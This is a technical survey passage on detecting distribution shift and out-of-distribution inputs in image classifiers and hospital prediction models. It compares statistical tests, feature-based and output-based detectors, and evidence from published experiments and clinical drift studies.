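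Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain why a single score cannot measure both how abnormal an input is and how much it changes a network's outputs. A few black pixels are plainly abnormal but barely change the outputs, while an adversarial perturbation is almost invisible but changes them drastically. They also prove that, under mild conditions, different distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of any one score. A detector that relies on one score can therefore fail to distinguish a harmless shift from a harmful one, whatever its threshold.

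## Testing batches of images through pixels, compressed inputs and classifier outputs

A two-sample test on batches of images can compare their pixels, a compressed version of the pixels, or the outputs of the classifier in use. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tried all three on the same simulated shifts, and tests on the classifier's outputs detected the most shifts.

### Compressing images before a test

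Rabanser and colleagues worked with MNIST's digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a method of compression to the training images.
2. Apply it to held-back images from the original distribution and to a batch of new images.
3. Test whether the two compressed batches could come from the same distribution, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Four of the methods reduced each image to 32 numbers. PCA kept 32 directions, which account for about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10. A sparse random projection computed 32 weighted sums of the pixels, with random weights that are mostly zero. The other two were autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. One was trained, and the other kept its random initial weights.

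Two more methods used a classifier trained on the ten categories; one kept its ten class probabilities and the other kept only the predicted class. The last method was a domain classifier, a network trained to tell new images from old ones. If it does better than guessing on images left out of its training, the two batches differ.

For most methods, the researchers ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number separately. This test compares the share of each batch that lies below a given value and takes the largest difference across all values. They divided the 5% threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), so a p-value had to be below 0.005 with ten class probabilities and below 0.000016 with CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values.

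The simulated shifts included random noise, adversarial perturbations, the removal of some or all images of one class, and combinations of rotation, translation and zoom. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned, and the batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. The table gives the share of shifts detected.

| What the test compares | Numbers per image | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
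|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 784 or 3,072 | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| PCA | 32 | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection | 32 | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 32 | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder | 32 | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Class probabilities | 10 | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class | 1 | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Compressing the images did little by itself to improve detection. PCA did no better than raw pixels with 100 or 1,000 images and worse with 10,000, perhaps because some shifts mainly affected the directions it discards. Class probabilities did better, which makes sense because irrelevant coordinates weaken a test and training makes a classifier less sensitive to many of them. The predicted class alone did much worse than the probabilities. For example, a shift that lowers the classifier's confidence from 95% to 70% changes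 the probabilities but not the predicted class.

The advantage of class probabilities also depended on the test. The researchers' second test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses all the numbers together to measure whether images resemble others in their own batch more than images in the other batch. With 1,000 new images, MMD detected 50% of shifts using class probabilities, 55% using raw pixels and 61% using the untrained autoencoder.

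Average detection rates also depend on which shifts the researchers simulated. With 1,000 images and separate tests on the class probabilities, Rabanser and colleagues detected 97% of the largest rotations, translations and zooms, but 10% of the weakest noise shifts and 23% of the medium ones. The noise results fit the earlier calculation that random noise moves a network's output much less than an aligned change of the same length.

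The test detected the removal of images from one class in only 40% of cases. Removing a tenth of one class lowers its share of the batch from 10% to about 9%, which is no more than the chance variation in a batch of 1,000. The detection rate rose to 70% with batches of 10,000 images.

### Why a classifier's outputs can be enough

Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed testing only a classifier's outputs in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). The method is called black-box shift detection because it needs no access to the classifier's inner workings. They designed it for label shift, in which only the mix of diagnoses changes.

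Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the new one, $y$ the true class and $\hat y$ the predicted class. If each disease looks the same, the classifier makes each kind of error on it as often as before, so

$$q(\hat y = i) = \sum_j p(\hat y = i \mid y = j)\, q(y = j).$$

The mix of predictions therefore depends only on the mix of diagnoses and on the confusion matrix, a fixed table of how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class. If this matrix is invertible, the mix of predictions changes if and only if the mix of diagnoses does.

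For example, suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who don't. If a share $\pi$ of patients has pneumonia, it flags a share $0.1 + 0.7\pi$. A rise in pneumonia from 1% to 5% of patients raises the flagged share from 10.7% to 13.5%, and the hospital can work backwards from 13.5% to 5% without any new diagnoses. If the classifier flagged patients with and without pneumonia equally often, the 0.7 would become zero, the matrix would not be invertible, and the predictions would carry no information about the rate of pneumonia.

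The argument also requires that every disease in the new data appeared in the training data, because a new disease has no column in the matrix.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST by removing some of the 5s. When they removed half, testing the classifier's outputs detected the shift more often than a kernel test (the type that includes MMD) on the pixels. Testing the outputs did nearly as well as a test that used the true labels, and it improved as the classifier received more training.

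### A harmful shift that leaves the outputs unchanged

The guarantee does not hold outside label shift. Suppose a melanoma classifier responds only to how dark a lesion is. At the clinic that supplied its training data, 1,000 photographs show 100 dark melanomas and 900 pale moles, and the classifier labels all of them correctly. At a second clinic, 1,000 photographs show 100 pale melanomas, 100 dark moles and 800 pale moles.

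Both clinics have 100 dark lesions, so the classifier diagnoses melanoma in 10% of the photographs at each. If the dark lesions are equally dark at both clinics and the pale ones equally pale, the class probabilities have the same distribution too. But at the second clinic the classifier misses every melanoma and wrongly flags 100 moles, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. No test on the classifier's outputs can detect this shift, however many photographs the clinic collects.

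The share of melanomas is 10% at both clinics, but melanomas look different at the second one, so this isn't label shift. If a lesion can still be diagnosed from the shape of its border, the relation between image and diagnosis is unchanged and this is a covariate shift. A test on the pixels could then detect it in principle, because the combinations of border and darkness have changed.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are trivial to construct, but suspect that they are extremely rare unless created on purpose. An exact match between output distributions would be a coincidence, but a test on a few hundred images will also miss a shift if the distributions approximately match. Classifiers also rely on cues, such as a ruler beside a mole, whose connection with the diagnosis can change from clinic to clinic.

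### Judging whether a detected shift is harmful

A p-value measures the evidence that two batches differ, not how much harm the difference does. Rabanser and colleagues therefore added a step to assess the harm. They obtained correct labels for the new images that the domain classifier most confidently identified as new, then measured the original classifier's accuracy on them. Low accuracy suggests that the shift is harmful.

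They report that this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones in their experiments. One harmless case used COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. The original batch showed the objects at 0 to 175 degrees, and the new batch showed them at 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected a clear difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop.

The tests also detected an accidental shift between MNIST's standard training and test images, a split that researchers usually treat as random. Many of the images that stood out were 6s. The training 6s lean slightly to the right, while the test 6s are more open and centred. A direct comparison of their pixels gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, although the difference is barely visible and the procedure classified it as harmless.

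The procedure needs far fewer labels than a full evaluation. Rabanser and colleagues found that labelling 0.1% to 1% of the sample gave a good approximation of accuracy on the new data. But the labelled images are the most unusual ones, so accuracy on them can overstate the damage. If a new camera supplies 10% of the images and the classifier gets half of those wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most five percentage points. Accuracy measured only on images from the new camera could fall by up to 50 points. To check whether the overall loss is within a stated tolerance, a clinic would also need to label a random sample.

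### Internal features and confidence scores

Testing a classifier's internal features is a compromise between testing pixels and testing outputs. The features contain more information than the outputs, including some that the classifier doesn't use. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences of this with two chest X-ray classifiers. Each computes 1,024 features, which a final linear layer turns into the outputs.

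They shifted the features in a direction that this layer maps to zero, using three sizes of shift for each classifier. The outputs changed by less than one part in a trillion. An MMD test on the features, compressed to 64 numbers with PCA, raised an alarm in all six cases, and the same test on the outputs raised none. The test on the features correctly detected a shift, but its alarms would have been false if used to warn of a change in accuracy.

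Badea and colleagues also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or brightening them. With batches of 200 images, the feature test detected 97% of the alterations and the output test detected 52%. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that had no effect on the five outputs they studied.

They then checked which test statistics could predict the damage. One measure of damage was the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The change in average predicted probabilities estimated this rise with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average damage from other alterations. But for loss of AUROC, the same statistic did 63% worse than guessing the average, while the feature test's statistic did 43% better.

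Which test better indicates harm therefore depends on how harm is measured. Raising every predicted probability by the same amount makes the probabilities less accurate but leaves the ranking of patients, and so the AUROC, unchanged. These results come from simulated alterations and fairly weak classifiers, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, so the exact ranking of the tests may not hold for other models.

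In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) reduce the classifier's outputs to one confidence score per image, which is high when the classifier puts most of its probability on one class. Using familiar images, they choose ten confidence thresholds and calculate a lower bound on the share of images that should score above each one. For example, at least 40% of images might score above one threshold and at least 80% above a lower one. The detector adds up how far the shares in a window of recent images fall below these bounds, and raises an alarm if the total is significantly above zero.

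The experiments used ImageNet photographs altered by noise, rotation, zoom or adversarial changes, as well as two collections of unusual photographs. AUROC measures how well a detector separates windows of altered images from windows of ordinary ones. With ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and windows of 50 images, the confidence method had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for separate tests on the class probabilities. With 1,000 images, the tests on class probabilities reached 1.00, while separate tests on the internal features reached only 0.86.

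The confidence method is also much faster, because it stores ten thresholds and bounds instead of comparing each window with all the familiar images. With a million familiar images, it took less than a thousandth of a second per window, compared with 95 seconds for the tests on class probabilities.

The method raises an alarm only when confidence falls. This avoids alarms when the new images are easier to classify, but a classifier can become confidently wrong without triggering an alarm. In the example of the two clinics, confidence doesn't change.

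### Explanations as the thing to test

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare how a model arrives at its predictions on old and new data. They use Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features. A feature's Shapley value is how much revealing it changes the expected prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. To detect a shift, they train a second model to distinguish Shapley values computed on old data from those computed on new data.

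One of their examples has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each with a standard normal distribution. They are independent in training but have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. The outcome is $X_1X_2$ plus a little noise. Each input's own distribution stays the same, so testing the inputs one at a time cannot detect the shift. With 50,000 samples from each distribution, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the two inputs gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The same tests on the Shapley values gave $3.9 \times 10^{-153}$ and $2.9 \times 10^{-148}$.

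If the model has learned the product exactly, revealing $X_1$ first leaves the expected prediction at 0, because $X_2$ is zero on average. Revealing $X_1$ second changes the expected prediction from 0 to $X_1X_2$. The Shapley value of $X_1$ is the average of these two changes, $X_1X_2/2$, and $X_2$ has the same value. Since the mean of $X_1X_2$ equals the correlation, the mean Shapley value of each input is half the correlation and rises from 0 to 0.1.

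The shift also raises the mean prediction from 0 to 0.2, so a test on the predictions would detect it too. A test on both inputs jointly would also detect it, as Mougan and colleagues confirm in a comparison of methods. The example therefore shows that testing inputs one at a time can miss a shift, but not that explanations are generally better than outputs for detecting shifts. The shift is harmless for a model that has learned the product, because the relationship between inputs and outcome is unchanged.

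In a second example, tests on explanations and predictions do give different results. In training, $X_1$ lies between 0 and 1, $X_2$ lies between 1 and 2, and the outcome is their sum. In the new data the two ranges are swapped. The sum has the same distribution as before, but the average contribution of $X_1$ rises by 1 and that of $X_2$ falls by 1, so a test on Shapley values detects the change and a test on predictions does not. A model that adds the inputs correctly is still right every time, so this shift is benign too.

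In a third example, the researchers shifted an input that had no effect on the outcome. The input's distribution changed, but the predictions and Shapley values did not change significantly, so the method raised no needless alarm. Shapley values are normally zero for an input that the model ignores, which is a limitation at the second clinic because a test on them would miss a change in the melanomas' borders.

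Mougan and colleagues state that their method can't detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy. They developed it for tabular data and leave open whether it would be useful for images.

### Drift alarms and measured performance in hospitals

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines shifts that were not simulated, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers ran MMD tests on an autoencoder's compression of the images, on the classifier's outputs and on both combined.

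In March 2020, COVID-19 made previously uncommon lung patterns frequent in the X-rays, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. The combined test raised an alarm during the first wave, after a delay, but the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. The alarm reflected a real change in the inputs, but a hospital that took it as a sign of lost accuracy would have been wrong by this measure.

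The stable average doesn't rule out harm. It combines 14 findings, and in simulated shifts the scores for individual findings moved more than the averages did. The labels also came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and a shift could affect the program's accuracy. Kore and colleagues add that checks on a labelled sample can mislead if the sample keeps an outdated mix of patients. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women. A sample with 90% men gives an accuracy of about 91%, but if 90% of patients are now women, its accuracy on current patients is about 81%. An alarm about the inputs could prompt the hospital to draw a new sample.

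The combined test's sensitivity varied a lot with the kind of change. With 4,000 images in each batch, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before the test detected it. An increase in male patients had to reach 40%, and with 500 images per batch, even larger increases did not trigger an alarm. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

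In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), alarms did coincide with worse predictions. The study used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals, two of which belong to the group that Kore and colleagues studied. It applied MMD tests to the outputs of a model that used laboratory results and other records, not images, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

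The tests detected differences between academic and community hospitals and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. These shifts lowered at least one of the two main measures of performance. For example, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after the changes in blood testing. The tests did not detect a shift when two hospitals upgraded a third blood test. They found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but found one in April 2020, during the first wave. The reported performance losses are for shifts the tests detected, so they provide little evidence about harmful shifts the tests missed.

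Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, also found a link between shifts and performance, using the records of over 40,000 patients at one American hospital from 2008 to 2019. They grouped the years by how similar the data were and, separately, by how well models trained in one year predicted deaths in another. The two groupings were significantly associated, and the data from before and after the hospital switched to new diagnosis codes fell into separate groups. But one switch in twelve years is weak evidence that such methods can predict a loss of performance in general.

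*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested the population stability index, a common measure that sorts data into bins and compares the share in each, in simulations of 30 days of monitoring. The index often raised false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 items. A Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms but often caused real shifts to go undetected. The paper also warns that engineers who receive too many alerts may ignore them or switch them off.

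Updating a model after every alarm may make it less accurate, even when the alarms are correct. Subasri and colleagues found that retraining after alarms improved their model's performance during the pandemic. But *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026), which studied models that learn continuously from a stream of data, found that having more correct alarms was correlated with higher error in 12 of 29 combinations of model, detector and data, and with lower error in only two. These correlations don't prove that the alarms caused the errors. One possible explanation is that restarting training at every alarm repeatedly discards knowledge that is still useful.

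## Classifiers trained on one kind of image and the shifts their features lose

A test on a classifier's features can detect a shift only if the features retain information about it. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a single kind of image, such as slides of tissue, removes most of the information that would reveal a different kind. Their measurements clearly show that the features shrink to a few directions, but the evidence that this causes detectors to fail is much weaker.

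### How features shrink to a few directions

Yang and colleagues call a dataset single-domain if all its classes share a visual setting, such as one type of microscope or one style of photograph. They trained a ResNet-50 on about two thirds of the classes in each of eight such datasets and held back the rest to serve as unfamiliar classes. The network turns each image into 2,048 features. A final linear layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the logits determine the class probabilities.

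All slides of colon tissue look like stained tissue, so this shared look doesn't help distinguish one tissue type from another. Training rewards the network only for giving the correct class a high probability, which does nothing to preserve features that register the shared look, and weight decay favors removing them.

A linear model illustrates the effect. Let an image be $x = ya + s$, where $y$ is the class (+1 or −1), $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is variation unrelated to the class. The features are $z = Ax$, and training adds a penalty for the size of $A$. Any response to directions perpendicular to $a$ raises the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best $A$ maps those directions to zero. If a new camera shifts every image in a direction perpendicular to $a$, the features do not change.

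To measure the compression in real networks, Yang and colleagues split the covariance matrix of the features into two parts:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}.$$

The first part is the spread of the class means around the overall mean, and the second is the spread of images around the mean of their own class. The means of $C$ classes lie in a subspace of at most $C-1$ dimensions, just as three points lie in a plane. If the images within each class have nearly the same features, almost all the variance is in $C-1$ directions, however many features the network has.

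The extreme case is neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues found in classifiers late in training. The features of each class contract to a single point, and these points are all the same distance from each other, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four.

The effective rank measures how many directions the variance occupies. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, then

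$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big).$$

Five directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 5. Two directions with shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4, because the second contributes little.

The table gives the results for the eight datasets and the false-positive rates of two detectors on images from other domains, including digits, house numbers, textures, everyday scenes and chest X-rays. All the rates are for the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images. The energy score is a confidence score computed from the logits.

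| Training images | Classes | Effective rank | Variance within classes | False positives, Mahalanobis | False positives, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 1% | 13% | 71% |
| Clothes | 7 | 6.2 | 3% | 6% | 16% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2% | 52% | 63% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7% | 4% | 79% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65% | 30% | 34% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6% | 14% | 50% |
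| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 77% | 14% | 35% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 90% | 47% | 71% |

In the first six datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes. The yoga network is unusual because most of its variance is within classes, but that variance also lies in very few directions. The networks for waste and rocks keep many more directions.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of images within each class. Training time is another possible cause. Each network made 300 passes over its training images, of which there were 108,060 for kidney tissue and 1,245 for rocks. The kidney network therefore took almost 90 times as many steps, so weight decay had much longer to remove unused directions.

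### The argument that detectors then fail

The class subspace is spanned by the few directions that hold most of the variance. Any feature vector is the sum of a part inside this subspace and a part outside it, $z = z_\parallel + z_\perp$. Yang and colleagues argue that detectors will miss a satellite image shown to a tissue classifier if its $z_\parallel$ resembles that of an ordinary slide and its $z_\perp$ is short.

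They prove a version of this for a detector that measures the distance from an image's features to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images:

$$W_1 \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2.$$

Here $W_1$ is the average amount by which the scores of familiar images would have to change to match the distribution of unfamiliar ones. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar images inside the class subspace is $\varepsilon$, and $\tau^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of $z_\perp$. If both are small, the two sets of scores are close together. (The square is too optimistic. The first step of the proof gives a term proportional to $\tau$, which is much larger than $\tau^2$ when $\tau$ is small.)

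Confidence scores such as the largest class probability and the energy score depend on the features only through the logits. Under neural collapse, the weights of the final layer line up with the class subspace, so a change in $z_\perp$, the part of the features outside that subspace, hardly affects the logits or the scores.

Mahalanobis distance should be harder to defeat, because it magnifies small differences in directions where familiar images hardly vary. Suppose the training features have a variance of 0.0001 in one such direction and an unfamiliar image's features lie 0.1 from the mean along it. That difference adds $0.01/0.0001 = 100$ to the squared distance. But programmers often add a constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable. If the constant is 0.01, the same difference adds only about 1. Yang and colleagues conclude that Mahalanobis distance also fails when $z_\perp$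 is short enough.

### Where the evidence disagrees

The bounds require $z_\perp$ to be short for unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. Training shortens it for training images, but not necessarily for a satellite image or a house number. Yang and colleagues measured it and found that unfamiliar images had more squared length outside the class subspace than familiar ones in 28 of 30 splits of the six compressed datasets and in all 10 splits of the other two. They had predicted this result, though it fits badly with an argument that relies on there being little outside the subspace.

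The measurement is consistent with the bounds, since the outside part could be longer for unfamiliar images and still be short. But a detector can still work when the gap between scores is small. If every familiar image scores between 0 and 0.01 and every unfamiliar one between 0.02 and 0.03, the average gap is only 0.02, yet the AUROC is 1. Detection depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of familiar scores, and compression reduces that spread too.

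The detection results are also the opposite of what the argument predicts. Mahalanobis distance had its lowest false-positive rate, 3.65%, on kidney tissue, one of the most compressed datasets. On the rock dataset, which kept by far the most directions, the rate was 46.54%. The rate averaged about 20% over the six compressed datasets and 31% over the other two. The datasets differ in many other ways, so these results do not prove that compression helps.

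The claim about confidence scores is better supported. On kidney tissue, the energy score had a false-positive rate of 79%, so the features contained a strong signal that did not carry through to the logits. The nearest-neighbour detector, which uses the same features as Mahalanobis distance but doesn't divide by the spread, had a rate of 32% and did worse than Mahalanobis distance on all eight datasets. This fits the idea that large differences between classes can obscure small but informative differences in other directions.

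Even for confidence scores, compression is a poor predictor of failure. The energy score's false-positive rate was 16% for clothes, with an effective rank of 6, and 71% for rocks, with an effective rank of 308. The rate averaged 52% for the compressed datasets and 53% for the others. Compression may explain why the logits don't capture a signal on kidney tissue, but the failures on rocks must have another cause.

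### Restoring directions with a second network

Yang and colleagues propose to preserve more directions during training with the help of a teacher, a second network whose weights stay fixed. Their teacher is DINOv2, which learned from a broad collection of images without labels. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the teacher's features for each training image and remove the directions that separate the class means. What remains reflects differences such as style, texture and lighting.
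2. Train the classifier to name the class and, through a temporary extra layer, to predict the remaining teacher features.
3. Discard the teacher and the extra layer, and apply any standard detector to the classifier's features.

With ResNet-50, this lowered the average false-positive rate on other domains by 11.6 percentage points for Mahalanobis distance, 10.8 for ViM (a detector described below) and 12.9 for nearest neighbours, according to the abstract. The full results give 12.3 points for nearest neighbours. For Mahalanobis distance, the reported average falls from 25.6% to 13.9%, but the figures for the individual datasets average 22.5% before and 15.6% after, a drop of only about 7 points.

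The gains were also uneven. The false-positive rate for Mahalanobis distance fell from 52% to 35% on food and from 47% to 34% on rocks, but rose slightly on yoga and waste. The yoga result does not fit the theory well, because the effective rank there rose from 4.5 to 47. However, false positives on yoga varied widely between splits, so the small change may be chance. On clothes, the energy score's false-positive rate rose from 16% to 54%.

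The rock features were hardly compressed to begin with, so the improvement on rocks suggests that undoing compression is only part of the explanation. Accuracy on rocks also rose from 67% to 74%, so the classifier may simply have learned better features from a teacher trained on many more images. When the classifier was also a DINOv2 network, and so had less to learn from the teacher, detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by less than one point.

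The teacher's own features have the opposite weakness. Mahalanobis distance on them had a false-positive rate of 1.09% for images from other domains, but 81.21% for unseen classes from the same domain. On colon tissue, the false-positive rate for unseen classes was 100% and the AUROC was 0.29, so the detector tended to score unseen tissue types as less unusual than familiar ones. The teacher easily distinguishes a tissue slide from a photograph of a street, but the differences between tissues are small compared with the other variation in its features.

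Classifiers trained with the teacher did better on unseen classes than the teacher alone, but still poorly. With Mahalanobis distance, their average false-positive rate was 59%, compared with 70% for classifiers trained the ordinary way. Yang and colleagues regard this problem as largely unsolved.

Like most standard benchmarks, these experiments include no benign shifts. Features that are more sensitive to style and texture could lead a detector to flag more slides from a new scanner, even if the classifier still labels the tissue correctly.

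### Detectors that split the feature space

Other methods leave the classifier unchanged and look for the most informative part of its features. ViM (virtual-logit matching) applies PCA to the training features and keeps the directions of greatest variance as the principal subspace. It then measures the length of the residual, the part of an image's features that lies outside this subspace. A long residual suggests an unfamiliar image. ViM appends this length to the classifier's logits as the logit of an extra class, so the score also depends on the original logits. It discards the residual's direction, and with it any information about how the image is unusual.

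In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth instead split the features by their effect on the classifier's decision. The final layer of an ImageNet classifier with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes maps at least 1,048 feature directions to zero, and many others have only a weak effect. The researchers rank all the directions by the strength of their effect, using the singular value decomposition of the final layer's weights. They call the strongest directions decisive and the rest insignificant, and choose the cutoff so that the two parts of a typical training image's feature vector have about the same length.

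A direction in feature space can have high variance but little effect on a classifier's decision. For example, adding the same number to all 1,000 logits leaves every class probability unchanged, so the feature direction that produces this shift has no effect on the prediction. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this direction aligned most closely with the direction of greatest variance, so PCA puts it in the principal subspace and leaves it out of the residual. When Zöngür and colleagues used a PCA residual to detect images very different from ImageNet's, the AUROC was 0.716. Moving this one direction into the residual raised it to 0.906, and splitting the feature space by effect on the decision instead of variance raised it to 0.927.

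Their score for the insignificant part is its average similarity, measured by angle, to the most similar training images. Which part works better depends on how unfamiliar the images are:

| Part of the features | AUROC, very different images | AUROC, similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 0.763 | 0.702 |
| Insignificant | 0.927 | 0.675 |
| All | 0.878 | 0.718 |

The final method, ActSub, combines a confidence score from the decisive part with the similarity score from the insignificant part. It adjusts the strongest features before computing the confidence score. Its AUROC was 0.970 for very different images and 0.842 for similar ones, compared with 0.965 and 0.814 for the best existing method tested.

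Zöngür and colleagues believe the insignificant directions are informative because training leaves them unchanged, so they behave like the features of a random network. Yang and colleagues believe training suppresses these directions. The two accounts may apply to different classifiers, since ImageNet's thousand classes cover a much wider range of scenes than tissue slides do. However, the success of Mahalanobis distance on kidney tissue suggests that useful information can remain outside the decisive directions even after training on one domain.

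Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, look at gradients instead of features. The gradient for an image lists how much the network's output would change if each of its weights changed slightly. In a well-trained network, images of the same class tend to have similar gradients. GradPCA averages the gradients of each class and finds the subspace that these averages span. For a new image with gradient $g$, measured from the overall mean, the score is

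$$s = \frac{\lVert \mathcal{P} g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $\mathcal{P}g$ is the part of $g$ inside the subspace. A score near 1 means that the image affects the network in a familiar way, and a low score marks it as OOD. The method ignores where in the subspace the gradient lies, so an odd mixture of familiar classes can still score 1. In its default form, it uses only the gradients for the last hidden layer.

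Seleznova and colleagues also prove that a detector of this type, whether it uses gradients or features, must fail if familiar images already fill every dimension that any image could reach. No image can then fall outside the familiar subspace. Compression can therefore help a detector by leaving more dimensions outside that subspace, but it does harm when the network compresses unfamiliar images into the same subspace.

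Their experiments, like the teacher results, suggest that broad training matters. The experiments compared two CIFAR-100 classifiers, one of which had first been trained on a much larger collection of images. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.907 with the more broadly trained classifier and 0.837 with the other, and GradPCA had 0.940 and 0.860. The two networks also differed in design, so earlier training may not account for the whole gap. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance again did better with the more broadly trained classifier (0.747 compared with 0.436), but GradPCA did worse (0.821 compared with 0.902).

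### Removing a known nuisance

Zhang and Ranganath, in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, change the classifier to ignore a nuisance its developers have named. They want to detect new objects in familiar settings, such as a faulty product on the usual factory floor. One test uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds. Most water birds appear over water, so a classifier can do fairly well by using the background. It may then label a picture of empty water as a water bird with high confidence.

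To break this link, they give each training image the weight

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)},$$

where $y$ is the type of bird and $z$ is the background. Suppose half of all the pictures show water birds, but 90% of those with a water background do. A water bird over water gets a weight of $0.5/0.9$, or 0.56, and a land bird over water gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Among 100 pictures with a water background, the 90 water birds and the 10 land birds then each have a total weight of 50, and the background no longer predicts the bird.

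For detectors that use features, training also includes a penalty if the features and the label together reveal the background. The resulting features keep the information that distinguishes the birds and discard as much about the background as possible.

On Waterbirds, the weights alone raised the energy score's AUROC for detecting pictures with no bird from 0.821 to 0.869. The full method usually improved detection with Mahalanobis distance too, but not in a test with coloured digits. Its main limitation is that someone has to identify the nuisance in advance, although a rough measure of it can be enough. Using the outer border of each picture instead of a background label worked about as well.

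The teacher method adds sensitivity to style and setting, which helps to catch images from another domain. Zhang and Ranganath's method instead removes sensitivity to the setting, which helps to catch new objects in a familiar one. A laboratory worried that staff will load the wrong kind of slide therefore needs the teacher method, while Zhang and Ranganath's is the one to use if the worry is an unknown disease on the usual slides.

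### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that no such adjustment can solve the underlying problem, which is that these detectors test for something other than whether an image comes from a different distribution. Detectors that use features test whether the image's features are far from those of training images, and detectors that use logits test whether the classifier's outputs don't clearly favor one class.

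Li and colleagues trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the network gave them nearly the same features. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. A classifier can also be uncertain about an image from its training distribution, such as an ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows several objects. Confidence scores barely distinguished such photographs from unfamiliar ones, with AUROCs of only about 0.6.

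Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features lack by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Detectors don't normally see the unfamiliar images in training, but even with this advantage the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from a collection of similar images. Its error was still more than 5% with features from a very large DINOv2 network. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any detector based on features, but strictly it is a limit only for linear detectors, and a curved boundary might do better.

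They also found that irrelevant directions weaken Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only the best principal components for a given set of unfamiliar images raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those components required having the images already, and the best choice for one set made detection worse on others. This is a serious problem for every method that splits the feature space, since the best split depends on a shift that hasn't happened yet. ViM, which chooses its split from training data alone, didn't consistently do better than simpler scores.

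Detecting where an image came from is often the wrong goal. Every photograph from a second clinic comes from a different distribution, so a perfect detector of origin would flag all of them, including those the classifier classifies correctly. Seleznova and colleagues take a more practical view, in which an image is effectively in-distribution only if the model can classify it correctly. On this view, a detector's dependence on the classifier can be an advantage, because the detector can ignore changes that don't affect the classifier's predictions.

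Li and colleagues partly agree. They observe that users often want a model to stay accurate under mild changes instead of flagging them, and that designers deliberately make predictions insensitive to such changes. Efforts to improve detection can reduce this robustness. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to make uncertain predictions on a set of outliers, its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

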